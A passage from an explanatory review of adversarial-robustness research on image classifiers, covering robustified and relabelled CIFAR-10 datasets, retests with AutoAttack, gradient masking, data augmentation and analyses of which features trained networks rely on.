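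Neither loss explains the remaining shortfall. Under attack, the source model scores 82.48% on ordinary photographs it has never seen, whereas the new network scores 77.33% on the images it trained on, which are neither unfamiliar nor of a different kind. Standard training has presumably fitted the robustified images partly with features that a small perturbation can upset. The images in the linear example above also allowed this, even though their source model was perfectly robust.

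*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later used the robustification procedure to build a test set for which, ideally, only robust features are useful. A network that does well on it must then be using some of those features, however it was trained. This assumes, as before, that the search leaves all other features uninformative.

### The relabelled datasets

Ilyas and colleagues also built another kind of training set that looks mislabelled to people. Readers often confuse it with the non-robust dataset. Both contain pictures of trucks labelled "horse", but the search does something different in each.

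| | Non-robust dataset | Relabelled datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The search starts from | a random training image | the training image itself |
| It tries to | match the representation of another image | make the source model predict a target class |
| Limit on the change (CIFAR-10) | none | ℓ2 0.5 |
| Stored label | the class of the image it matched | the target class |

A relabelled dataset is in effect a collection of adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack targeted. The attack takes 100 PGD steps against a network with standard training. In one version of the dataset, the target class is random. In the other, the target is always the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every horse is labelled "ship".

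Networks trained on these images reach the following clean accuracies on the ordinary, correctly labeled test set. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with an adversarially trained source model.

| Training set | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard source model | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust source model | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, standard source model | 87.9% | 64.4% |

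With random targets, the animal or vehicle visible in the picture doesn't predict the label, so a network has to rely mostly on the perturbation. It learns enough from the perturbations to classify 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly.

The version with fixed targets is a harder test, because the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly but is misleading on the test set. A network that learned only the visible content would call every real cat a deer and score zero. The actual network gives the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so its predictions reflect the perturbations more often than the visible shapes.

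The result reverses with a robust source model. A change of 0.5 is usually too small to alter a robust network's prediction, so the search cannot add a strong pattern of the target class. The network trained on fixed targets gives the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the shifted class for 65.5%, so it mostly learned the wrong labels from the visible content. The network trained on random targets still reaches 25.2% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so even these perturbations contain some information about the target.

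The contrast between the two source models depends partly on when test accuracy was measured. Accuracy fell during training on the datasets made with a robust source model, and Ilyas and colleagues report the final value rather than the highest. They had no sound way to choose an earlier stopping point, because any held-out images would also have had altered labels.

They also tested two of the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test photographs, in case years of work on the original test set had biased the results. The network trained on fixed targets reached 44% accuracy and the one trained on random targets 55%. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images and plotted the results, which they did not do for the robustified dataset. Adversarial examples made for the source model most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

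None of these networks is meant to be robust. The relabelled datasets show that the patterns an attacker exploits are often real evidence about the class, not just accidents of one network. If the patterns were only accidents, there would be few fragile features to remove from a dataset. But the relabelled datasets do not test whether the robustified images are free of such features.

### A repetition in off-road driving

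Robustified datasets have had little testing outside image classification. Deoli, Vierling and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, tested them on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They wanted to help an off-road truck recognise the surfaces in front of it.

They combined two collections of off-road photographs into 1,442 images with ten classes, and used 794 of the images for training. They trained two segmentation networks, U-Net and LinkNet, adversarially, each once under an ℓ2 attack and once under an ℓ∞ attack. This gave four source models and four robustified datasets. Their search ran for 100 iterations, compared with 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

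They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the prediction and the correct answer both cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A perfect score is 1. After standard training on the original photographs, both networks scored 0.69 on the unaltered validation images. After standard training on robustified images, they scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on the same validation images.

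The networks fitted the robustified training images well, scoring 0.68 to 0.72, so the problem arose when they were tested on ordinary photographs. Their validation loss was five to eight times that of networks trained on the original images. A loss that high usually means that a network is confident in many of its wrong answers. Distributional shift would produce this pattern, although the small size of the training set, 794 images, could also have contributed.

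Deoli and colleagues did not attack the networks trained on robustified images, so the experiment does not measure their robustness. They had already attacked their other networks, including the standard U-Net, which fell to 0.48 under the ℓ2 attack and 0.39 under the ℓ∞ attack. The same test on the networks trained on robustified images would have shown whether the method works for segmentation. They also warn that the scores are misleading, because the predicted maps looked poor and often failed to separate the surfaces properly. They blame ambiguous classes and too little data.

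Their account of how they built the dataset raises another doubt. They describe a search from a random starting image, as in the 2019 procedure, but then write that they combined the resulting change with the original image. If the original photograph remained in the result, so would its fragile patterns, and the dataset would not be robustified in the intended sense.

### What the control leaves open

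The CIFAR-10 comparison shows that the training images matter. The robustified and non-robust datasets have the same labels, and the networks trained on them had the same loss and settings, so the difference between 48.20% and 0.82% can only come from the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to adversarial examples is a property of the dataset and not necessarily of standard training. The evidence supports this conclusion for the attacks they ran.

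It is harder to determine why the images matter, because changing the source model changes them in several ways. The robustified images differ much more from their starting pictures than the control images do, and they look like their labels. Fragile patterns may also be weaker in them, as the theory of robust features predicts. But the images may also contain traces of how a particular robust network responds to pixels, and a new network that learns from these traces would partly imitate the robust one.

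Training on robustified images may also produce a network whose gradients are a poor guide for PGD, in which case much of the 48% is not robustness. The non-robust control cannot rule this out, because the network trained on it might have more useful gradients. Stronger attacks can settle that question. Separating purified features from imitation is harder, because any dataset made with a robust source model could involve both.

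## Retests with stronger attacks and other training recipes

Later researchers trained new networks on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack. The first group found almost no robustness. A second group used the same attacks with a more conventional training recipe and found robustness close to the 2019 result. To judge between these findings, readers need to know how PGD can miss adversarial examples and how AutoAttack finds them.

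### How PGD can overstate robustness

PGD works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker. Their new attacks worked around this problem and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

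Most of these defences obfuscated the gradient by design. Some included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Training alone can also leave a network with useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues call the general problem gradient masking and use "obfuscated gradients" only for the designed kind, but later papers often use the second term for both.

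They also list warning signs. An attacker who can see the gradient has more information than one who can't, so an attack that ignores gradients should not do better than PGD. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step. Random guesses within the budget should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger budget should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit it should always succeed, since the attacker could replace an image of a horse with one of a truck.

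Extreme confidence, which the 2019 checks allowed for, can produce useless gradients in a completely ordinary network. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (Z_i - Z_y),$$

where Z again stands for the class scores. When p_y is almost 1, the probabilities of all the other classes are almost 0, so every term nearly disappears, however strongly the scores themselves respond to the pixels.

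Ignoring the other classes, if the score for "horse" is 2 higher than the score for "truck", the probability of "truck" is about 0.12, which leaves a usable gradient. If the difference is 20, the probability is about two in a billion. If it is 200, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, as it does anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵. An ℓ∞ attack needs only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with tiny values, but a gradient of zero has no sign and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

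Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, studied a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. They divided all its class scores by the same constant. This didn't change any prediction, because the highest score stayed the highest, but it made PGD much more effective. On the original scores, even their improved version of PGD lowered the accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Their complete set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

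### AutoAttack's four components

That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run with the same settings on every network, so that a weak result can't come from a tester's poor choice of settings.

| Component | What it looks for | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget | gradient of the loss |
| APGD-T | a change that makes a chosen wrong class win | gradient of a loss based on class scores |
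| FAB-T | the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class win | gradients of the class scores |
| Square Attack | any change that makes the prediction wrong | class scores only |

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps twice as long as the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, so the 2,500 steps in the 2019 check are weaker evidence than they seem, although that check also varied the step size.

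APGD-T differs from APGD-CE mainly in its loss. In its simplest form, this loss is

$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the lead of the correct class, as in the Carlini–Wagner loss. The denominator cancels the overall scale. If the scores are 200 for "horse", 0 for "truck" and −50 for "deer", the loss is −200/250 = −0.8. If a network gives the same three classes 2, 0 and −0.5, the loss is again −0.8, so extreme confidence has no effect. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and, on CIFAR-10, tries all nine.

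Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help the attack. It never computes a gradient, so obfuscated gradients can't stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Together they can lower accuracy more than any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. On one network, the best attack alone left 20.44% accuracy and the four together left 18.50%. Using several attacks also helps when one of them fails. Another network kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0.00% against APGD-T.

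Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The drops were much smaller for conventional adversarial training. One of the networks, trained at ℓ2 0.5, has the same clean accuracy as the 2019 source model, 90.83%, and may well be that model. Its robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 is 69.24% under AutoAttack, within two points of the figure Ilyas and colleagues gave for their source model. The source model's own robustness is therefore real, even if robustified datasets have problems.

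### Four small networks that fail under AutoAttack

Nikolaos Tsilivis, Jingtong Su and Julia Kempe ran the first of these retests in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* They made a new robustified version of CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ attack as the source model, and gave four smaller networks standard training on it. The networks were a "simple CNN" with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and one linear layer; two older designs, AlexNet and VGG11; and ResNet20, a small relative of the ResNet-50.

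The table shows their results at ℓ∞ 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives results for the same architectures after adversarial training on the original photographs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
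| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

The PGD results alone are suspicious. With standard training on the altered images, the simple CNN keeps nearly nine-tenths of its clean accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255. With adversarial training, the same architecture scores only 31.49% against the same attack, more than 20 points lower. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network loses about five more points, while the network trained on altered images loses all its remaining accuracy.

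Ilyas and colleagues used a source model trained under an ℓ2 attack to make their published robustified dataset, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the test with those images, using ℓ2 budgets of 128/255 and 64/255 (about 0.5 and 0.25).

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD (ℓ2 0.5) | AutoAttack (ℓ2 0.5) | AutoAttack (ℓ2 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
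| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

This test is close to the original experiment, with the same images, norm and budgets, but the results are very different. At a budget of 0.5, every network except VGG11 scores below 1%. At the smaller budget, VGG11's 26.33% is too high to dismiss. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 4.49% at that budget in 2019, against a weaker attack. The other three networks score at most six points higher than the ResNet-50 did, and it is hard to say how much they gained from the robustified images without a matching test of the same small networks trained on ordinary photographs.

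### Why the gradients vanished

The four components of AutoAttack give very different results when they run separately. These are the accuracies on the ℓ∞ version of the dataset at 8/255:

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 52.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| AlexNet | 21.36% | 0.10% | 1.56% | 0.93% |
| VGG11 | 29.72% | 1.09% | 4.39% | 4.62% |
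| ResNet20 | 9.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Square Attack does far better than APGD-CE on every network even though it uses no gradients, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. But APGD-T and FAB-T also work, and they do use gradients, so the class scores must still change with the pixels in a way an attacker can follow. Only the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has become useless, as expected from the formula above for a network with extreme confidence.

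Tsilivis and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the simple CNN's loss and the size of its gradient on test images throughout training. Both gradually fell towards zero on images the network classified correctly and kept growing on those it misclassified. By the end, the network was extremely confident about nearly every test image, including the ones it got wrong. With adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on all images together, and the network's confidence was lower than its accuracy.

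Another clue is when the robustness appears during training. They describe this most clearly for a related dataset made with their own method, adv-KIP. The simple CNN quickly learned to classify images, but its accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs (passes through the training set), once the training loss had reached zero. They describe the curves for the robustified dataset as remarkably similar. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower the loss slightly by making its scores larger. Larger scores hardly change the predictions, but they shrink the cross-entropy gradient, so more images appear to withstand PGD.

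Their method of choosing networks probably made matters worse. They trained for up to 2,000 epochs, tried several learning rates, and kept the network with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If only some runs had useful gradients, this rule would favour the runs without them. It might also have discarded networks with slightly more genuine robustness, so the robustified images might allow better AutoAttack figures than the ones they reported.

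Their diagnosis doesn't easily apply to the 2019 network. If overconfidence had been hiding adversarial examples there, the Carlini–Wagner attack should have found many of them, because its gradient does not vanish as p_y approaches 1. In a check at ℓ2 0.25, it did no better than PGD, so the failure seen in the four small networks is unlikely to explain the original result at that budget.

### The effect of data augmentation

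Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that the four small networks were trained without data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image every time it is used, usually by mirroring it or shifting it a few pixels. Nearly everyone who trains networks on CIFAR-10 uses augmentation, and Ilyas and colleagues did too.

Li and colleagues tested how much data augmentation matters. They made their own robustified CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2-trained source model, then used standard training to fit a new ResNet-18 to it with each kind of augmentation, keeping all other settings the same. They measured all robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

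| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Mirroring | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Random shifts | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Mirroring and shifts | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Mirroring, shifts and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Mirroring and shifts together more than double the robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 and nearly triple it at ℓ∞ 4/255. Clean accuracy rises by only four points. Most of the benefit comes from the shifts, and colour changes add little.

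The earlier checkerboard example suggests one reason. Moving the image sideways by one pixel puts every black square where a white square was, so the feature changes sign. Random shifts of up to four pixels in each direction change the sign about half the time, so the checkerboard's average agreement with the label almost disappears. Mirroring a 32-pixel-wide image also changes the sign, so mirroring images half the time during training has the same effect. The other feature in that example, the brightness of the top half compared with the bottom half, barely changes. Augmentation could therefore remove some fragile patterns that the search for robustified images left behind.

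Augmentation can't remove all of them, because ordinary networks trained on the original photographs with augmentation still have almost no robustness. Another possibility is that augmentation helps by making the training images harder to memorise, so that the network would become overconfident later. Li and colleagues do not separate the two explanations. Their comparison also includes no PGD results for the network without augmentation, so it doesn't show whether that network had obfuscated gradients or was just less robust.

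### Other differences between the experiments

The results at ℓ2 0.5 now look like this. The 2019 figure comes from PGD and all the others from AutoAttack.

| Experiment | New network | Augmentation | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | yes | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | mirroring and shifts | 19.49% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | none | 8.24% |
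| Tsilivis and colleagues | VGG11 | none | 6.94% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | ResNet20 | none | 0.19% |

With a recipe like the original one, accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2.36 points below the 21.85% measured with PGD in 2019. Part of that gap could come from the smaller network or the different source model, so weak testing seems to account for little of the 21.85%. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on robustified images against ℓ∞ 4/255 attacks and measured 14.35% accuracy with 1,000 steps of PGD and 12.37% with AutoAttack. PGD overstated robustness there by about two points, compared with more than 50 for the simple CNN.

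Missing augmentation explains only part of the difference between the two retests. Without augmentation, the ResNet-18 still scores 8.24%, whereas the ResNet20 scores 0.19%. Several other parts of the recipe could explain the rest.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained four architectures the same way, and their AutoAttack results at ℓ2 0.5 range from 0.19% to 6.94%, so the architecture has some effect. Nobody has trained their small networks with the conventional recipe, or a ResNet-50 with theirs.

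**Optimiser.** They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum (each update also continues part of the previous one) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Weight decay could limit overconfidence, because large scores usually need large weights. None of these experiments changes only the optimiser.

The small networks trained for up to 2,000 epochs and the ResNet-18 for 50. If false robustness begins to appear after about 250 epochs, as it did for the simple CNN, the ResNet-18 stopped training long before that point. Testing a single network with AutoAttack every 50 epochs would show whether and when false robustness appears, and would take little compute, but none of the retests did this.

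**Choice of the final network.** Selecting the final network by PGD accuracy is another possible cause that has not been tested separately. A direct test would be to select one network by PGD accuracy and another by AutoAttack accuracy from the same set of runs.

To make their robustified images, Li and colleagues used a smaller source model than the 2019 experiment, a ResNet-18, and search steps of size 1.0 instead of 0.1. They also varied the attack used to train the source model. Under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, images from an ℓ2-trained source gave an average accuracy of 18.93%, and images from an ℓ∞-trained source gave 14.14%. The difference of almost five points is several times the variation between runs. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* had earlier compared source models and found a much smaller effect, but it used only a one-step attack.

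So augmentation and the source model's training are the only differences that have had a fairly clean test under AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that the 2019 claim of robustness was wrong. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that robustified images do not reliably produce a robust network and that, when they don't, PGD can give a badly misleading result. None of the retests attacked the original 2019 network.

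### Training without labels

Li and colleagues then asked whether robustified images would also produce robust networks under other methods of training. They tried three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without their labels:

- In contrastive learning, the network sees two altered copies of each image and learns to give them similar representations, and to give other images different ones.
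- In masked-image modelling, it learns to fill in parts of the image that the researchers have hidden.
- In diffusion training, it learns to remove random noise from an image.

After this first stage, they trained a linear classifier on the representations, using the labels. They attacked the combined network with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, using the version for randomized networks where necessary.

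The robustness nearly disappeared. They score each dataset by its lowest accuracy across four methods, the three above and ordinary supervised training. That score is 0.23% for images from a supervised source model, 1.16% for images from a source model trained with a robust form of contrastive learning, and 0.00% for the original photographs. Masked-image and diffusion training did slightly better than contrastive training, but none of the three gave more than trivial robustness. Adding augmentation when training the linear classifier did not help.

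The networks trained on robustified images still learned to classify clean images. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, each training method reached at least 79% of the clean accuracy that it reached with the original photographs. With the non-robust dataset, the lowest figure was 31%.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the robust features in these images are not robust in general, and that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. The first conclusion goes further than the 2019 claim. Drawing the starting images at random only keeps leftover patterns from predicting the label, and self-supervised training doesn't use labels. Contrastive learning aims to distinguish each picture from all the others, so faint traces of a truck in a horse picture are quite useful to it, even though they don't help predict "horse".

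The linear classifier can't easily repair this afterwards, because it can only weight the numbers from the first stage. If one of those numbers mixes a horse shape with a fragile leftover pattern, the classifier can't use the shape without the pattern. The experiment does rule out the stronger claim that the images would make any network robust, however it learned from them, which the name "robust dataset" might suggest.

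### How much robustness remains

Crawford and colleagues published another retest in January 2026, using a training recipe much closer to the original. They trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs with augmentation, momentum and weight decay. Their source model was adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They tested every network with a 100-step PGD attack that pushes each image toward a chosen wrong class.

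| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 3/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Robustified dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At a perturbation budget of 3/255, the contrast that Ilyas and colleagues reported remains. The network trained on robustified images scores 42.2%, while the non-robust control scores no better than an ordinary network. At 5/255, the robustified network's score drops to 9.3%, while adversarial training still gives 78.8%. At 8/255, the standard budget for ℓ∞ comparisons, the networks trained on the robustified and non-robust datasets both score 2.0%.

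This attack is not AutoAttack, so 42.2% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy, and the true figure is probably lower. Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain most of that accuracy. If the gradient were zero around an image, the attack would fail at any budget, but it succeeds on almost every image once the budget reaches 8/255. The small networks of Tsilivis and colleagues behaved differently, and the simple CNN kept 52.91% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

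At the standard budget of ℓ∞ 8/255, networks trained on robustified images have almost no robustness under either recipe, so the retests disagree much less there than their PGD results suggest. PGD is enough to show this lack of robustness with the conventional recipe, while the other recipe requires AutoAttack. The retests do differ at smaller budgets, where the conventional recipe leaves modest robustness. At ℓ2 0.5, for example, about 19% of test images withstand AutoAttack, compared with 69.24% for the adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein tested.

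The benefit also depends on the dataset. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a ResNet-18 and 20 epochs of training. Standard training on the original SVHN images already gives 47.7% accuracy at 3/255, and the robustified images raise this to 66.3%. This improvement of about 19 points is half of what it was on CIFAR-10, but some of it remains at 8/255, where accuracy rises from 4.0% to 12.7%, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to fragile features that the new networks still learn from the robustified images.

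## What the trained models rely on: purified features or traces of the source model

A network trained conventionally on robustified images still classifies about 19% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 0.5. The two main explanations for this remaining robustness are purification and imitation. The purification explanation is that the search removed most of the fragile patterns, so the network had little to learn from except robust features. The imitation explanation is that the images record how one particular source model responds to pixels, and a new network that fits them recovers part of that response.

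Both explanations predict some robustness, so its existence can't decide between them. They make different predictions about other things.

| | Purification | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the new network | makes little difference | matters, with the best results when it resembles the source model |
| Choice of source model | equally robust sources are interchangeable | each source leaves its own traces, including some of its mistakes |
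| Features the new network learns | robust, like those of the source model | robust only in part |
| Attacks that still succeed | mostly exploit accidents of one network | exploit whatever the images failed to pass on |

The trained models can rely on both purified features and traces of the source model, since using robust features is part of how a robust source model behaves. The two explanations differ on whether another robust network, trained independently, would have put the same patterns into the images.

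### What a change of architecture can show

Ilyas and colleagues argue from their results with other architectures that the new network doesn't copy the source model's weights. This is a good argument about weights, because a weight in a ResNet-50 has no counterpart in a network with different layers.

However, a network can learn another network's function without copying its weights. For example, one network might double its input with a single weight of 2, while another multiplies by 4 and then by 0.5. Anyone who saw only the inputs and outputs could build either. Knowledge distillation depends on this, since the student is often smaller than the teacher and has a different design. The check with other architectures therefore rules out copied weights but not a copied function, which is the more plausible kind of imitation.

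Changing the architecture may also be a fairly weak test. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 when all three learn from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if both are ResNet-50s. So networks that learn from labels seem to pick up similar patterns whatever their architecture, and might pick up traces of a source model just as readily.

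Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it still learned to classify the original test set. He argues that the network was learning from a model's errors, and that training on the relabelled datasets is a special case of this. Robustified images have correct labels, so any traces of the source model must be in the pixels, where they are harder to identify.

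### A measure that separates features from quirks

Crawford and colleagues investigated why networks trained on robustified images are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones. For example, the former scored 2.0% and the latter 61.6% on CIFAR-10 under the paper's PGD attack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

One possible reason is that robust features protect a network only against attacks that alter features, and some attacks don't. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and that are useless as training data for a new network. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs. If training on robustified images removed fragile features but left the bugs, the bugs could account for the gap.

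To find out, they trained four companion networks for each network they attacked, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Let f̃ be the average of the companions' outputs. For an image x of class y that an attack δ turns into class t, they compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The denominator ρ is the average distance between the companions' outputs for an unaltered image of class y and one of class t. A score near 1 means the attack changed the companions' outputs about as much as replacing a horse with a truck would. A score near 0 means the attack fooled one network but hardly affected the rest.

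Suppose the companions give a photograph probabilities of 0.95 for "horse" and 0.05 for "truck", and typically give truck photographs the reverse. If an attack changes their average to 0.10 for "horse" and 0.90 for "truck", the score is about 0.93. If it changes the average only to 0.94 and 0.06, the score is about 0.02, even if the attacked network now gives "truck" a probability of almost 1.

The measure relies on networks trained on the same data from different starting points learning very similar decision boundaries. If they do, a perturbation that changes every network's output must have changed a pattern they all learned. Earlier studies support this assumption for convolutional networks, but Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

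In the first of two checks, they used Nakkiran's method to build attacks that push one network toward the target class while its companion networks still predict the correct one. Networks trained on relabelled datasets made from these attacks reached only 11.3% clean accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary adversarial examples. So perturbations that don't transfer contain almost nothing that helps to classify real photographs.

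The other check was to randomly shift, mirror, rotate and recolour the attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct class.

### Most successful attacks change shared features

The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10, meaning that they moved the companions by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes.

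| Training of the attacked network | ℓ∞ 3/255 | ℓ∞ 5/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Robustified dataset, standard training | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| Original images, adversarial training | not reported | 42.8% | 36.6% |

At a budget of 8/255, nine in ten successful attacks on the robustified-data network moved the companions past the threshold of 0.10. That threshold is low, so some of these attacks may still succeed largely because of a quirk. But Crawford and colleagues conclude from the full distribution that most attacks at this budget change features.

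A rough calculation shows how little the bugs can explain. At 8/255, the attack lowers this network's accuracy from 84.5% to 2.0%, so it spoils about 82.5% of all test images. Only 9.6% of those attacks score below 0.10, which is about 8% of the test set. The adversarially trained network falls from 87.8% to 61.6%, and its low-scoring attacks make up about 10% of the test set. So the two networks lose a similar number of images to near-pure quirks. The difference is in the other attacks, which spoil about 75% of the test set for one network and 17% for the other. (The attack finds one perturbation per image, so an image lost to a changed feature might have been vulnerable to a quirk too.)

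This counts against the strong form of purification, which predicts that the remaining weaknesses would mostly be accidents of one network, but it does not establish imitation. The companions trained on the same robustified images, so they would all have learned any traces the source model left there, and an attack on those traces would count as a change of features. The scores show that the weakness is shared, but not whether the pattern behind it also exists in ordinary photographs. Training a second set of companions on the original photographs would help settle that.

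Crawford and colleagues also measured the robustness of features more directly, but not for the network trained on robustified data. They used the companions' gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction by altering features. Its average ℓ∞ size was about 3/255 for standard training and 13/255 for adversarial training. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but features were as easy to alter as before. A network can therefore have some protection against bugs without having robust features.

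On the SVHN house numbers, the scores separate the networks less clearly. At 8/255, 14.0% of successful attacks on the robustified-data network scored below 0.10, compared with 10.3% for standard training and 9.4% for adversarial training. Most attacks changed shared features in all three cases, although the adversarially trained network was much harder to attack.

### The second-order dataset

Crawford and colleagues then examined the features themselves by running the rewriting search again, with the network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images as the source model. This produced a second-order dataset, which shows what that network's representation layer records about an image.

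The second-order images mostly still look like their starting images, as those in the non-robust dataset do. If the network had learned its source model's features, a horse rewritten from a truck should again look like a horse. The same happened on SVHN. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new networks use incoherent, non-robust features, which have come back even though the training images were meant to exclude them.

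A simpler reading is that the second-order images mainly show how easily small changes move the new network's representation, which is not surprising in a network with 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon rewrote the same images through source models of increasing robustness. The less robust the source, the closer the result stayed to its starting image, because a small change to the pixels was enough to match the target's representation. This fits the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues had found between standard and robust networks.

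They do help locate the weakness, because the search uses only the representation layer, not the final classifier. If the network had learned robust features and merely combined them badly, the search would still have had to change the image substantially.

The comparison is also entirely visual. Crawford and colleagues don't report how far the search moved the pixels, or how a network trained on the second-order images performs. A partial loss of robustness and a complete one might look much the same in a handful of small pictures. Comparing how far the pixels moved in the robustified, non-robust and second-order datasets would give a scale for judging the loss.

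### Robust features built from fragile ones

In the earlier linear example, fragile signal got into the images because the source model gave some weight to a fragile value. But if there is entanglement, meaning that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, even a perfect source model could not separate them.

A robust feature can be made entirely of fragile ones. Suppose that 400 pixel values each equal 0.05y, where the label y is +1 or −1, and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. (As before, the example ignores the valid pixel range.) Each value predicts the label perfectly but is fragile, because an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can move it from 0.05y to −0.45y. The sum of the values is robust. It equals 20y, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.5 × √400 = 10, so it always keeps the correct sign.

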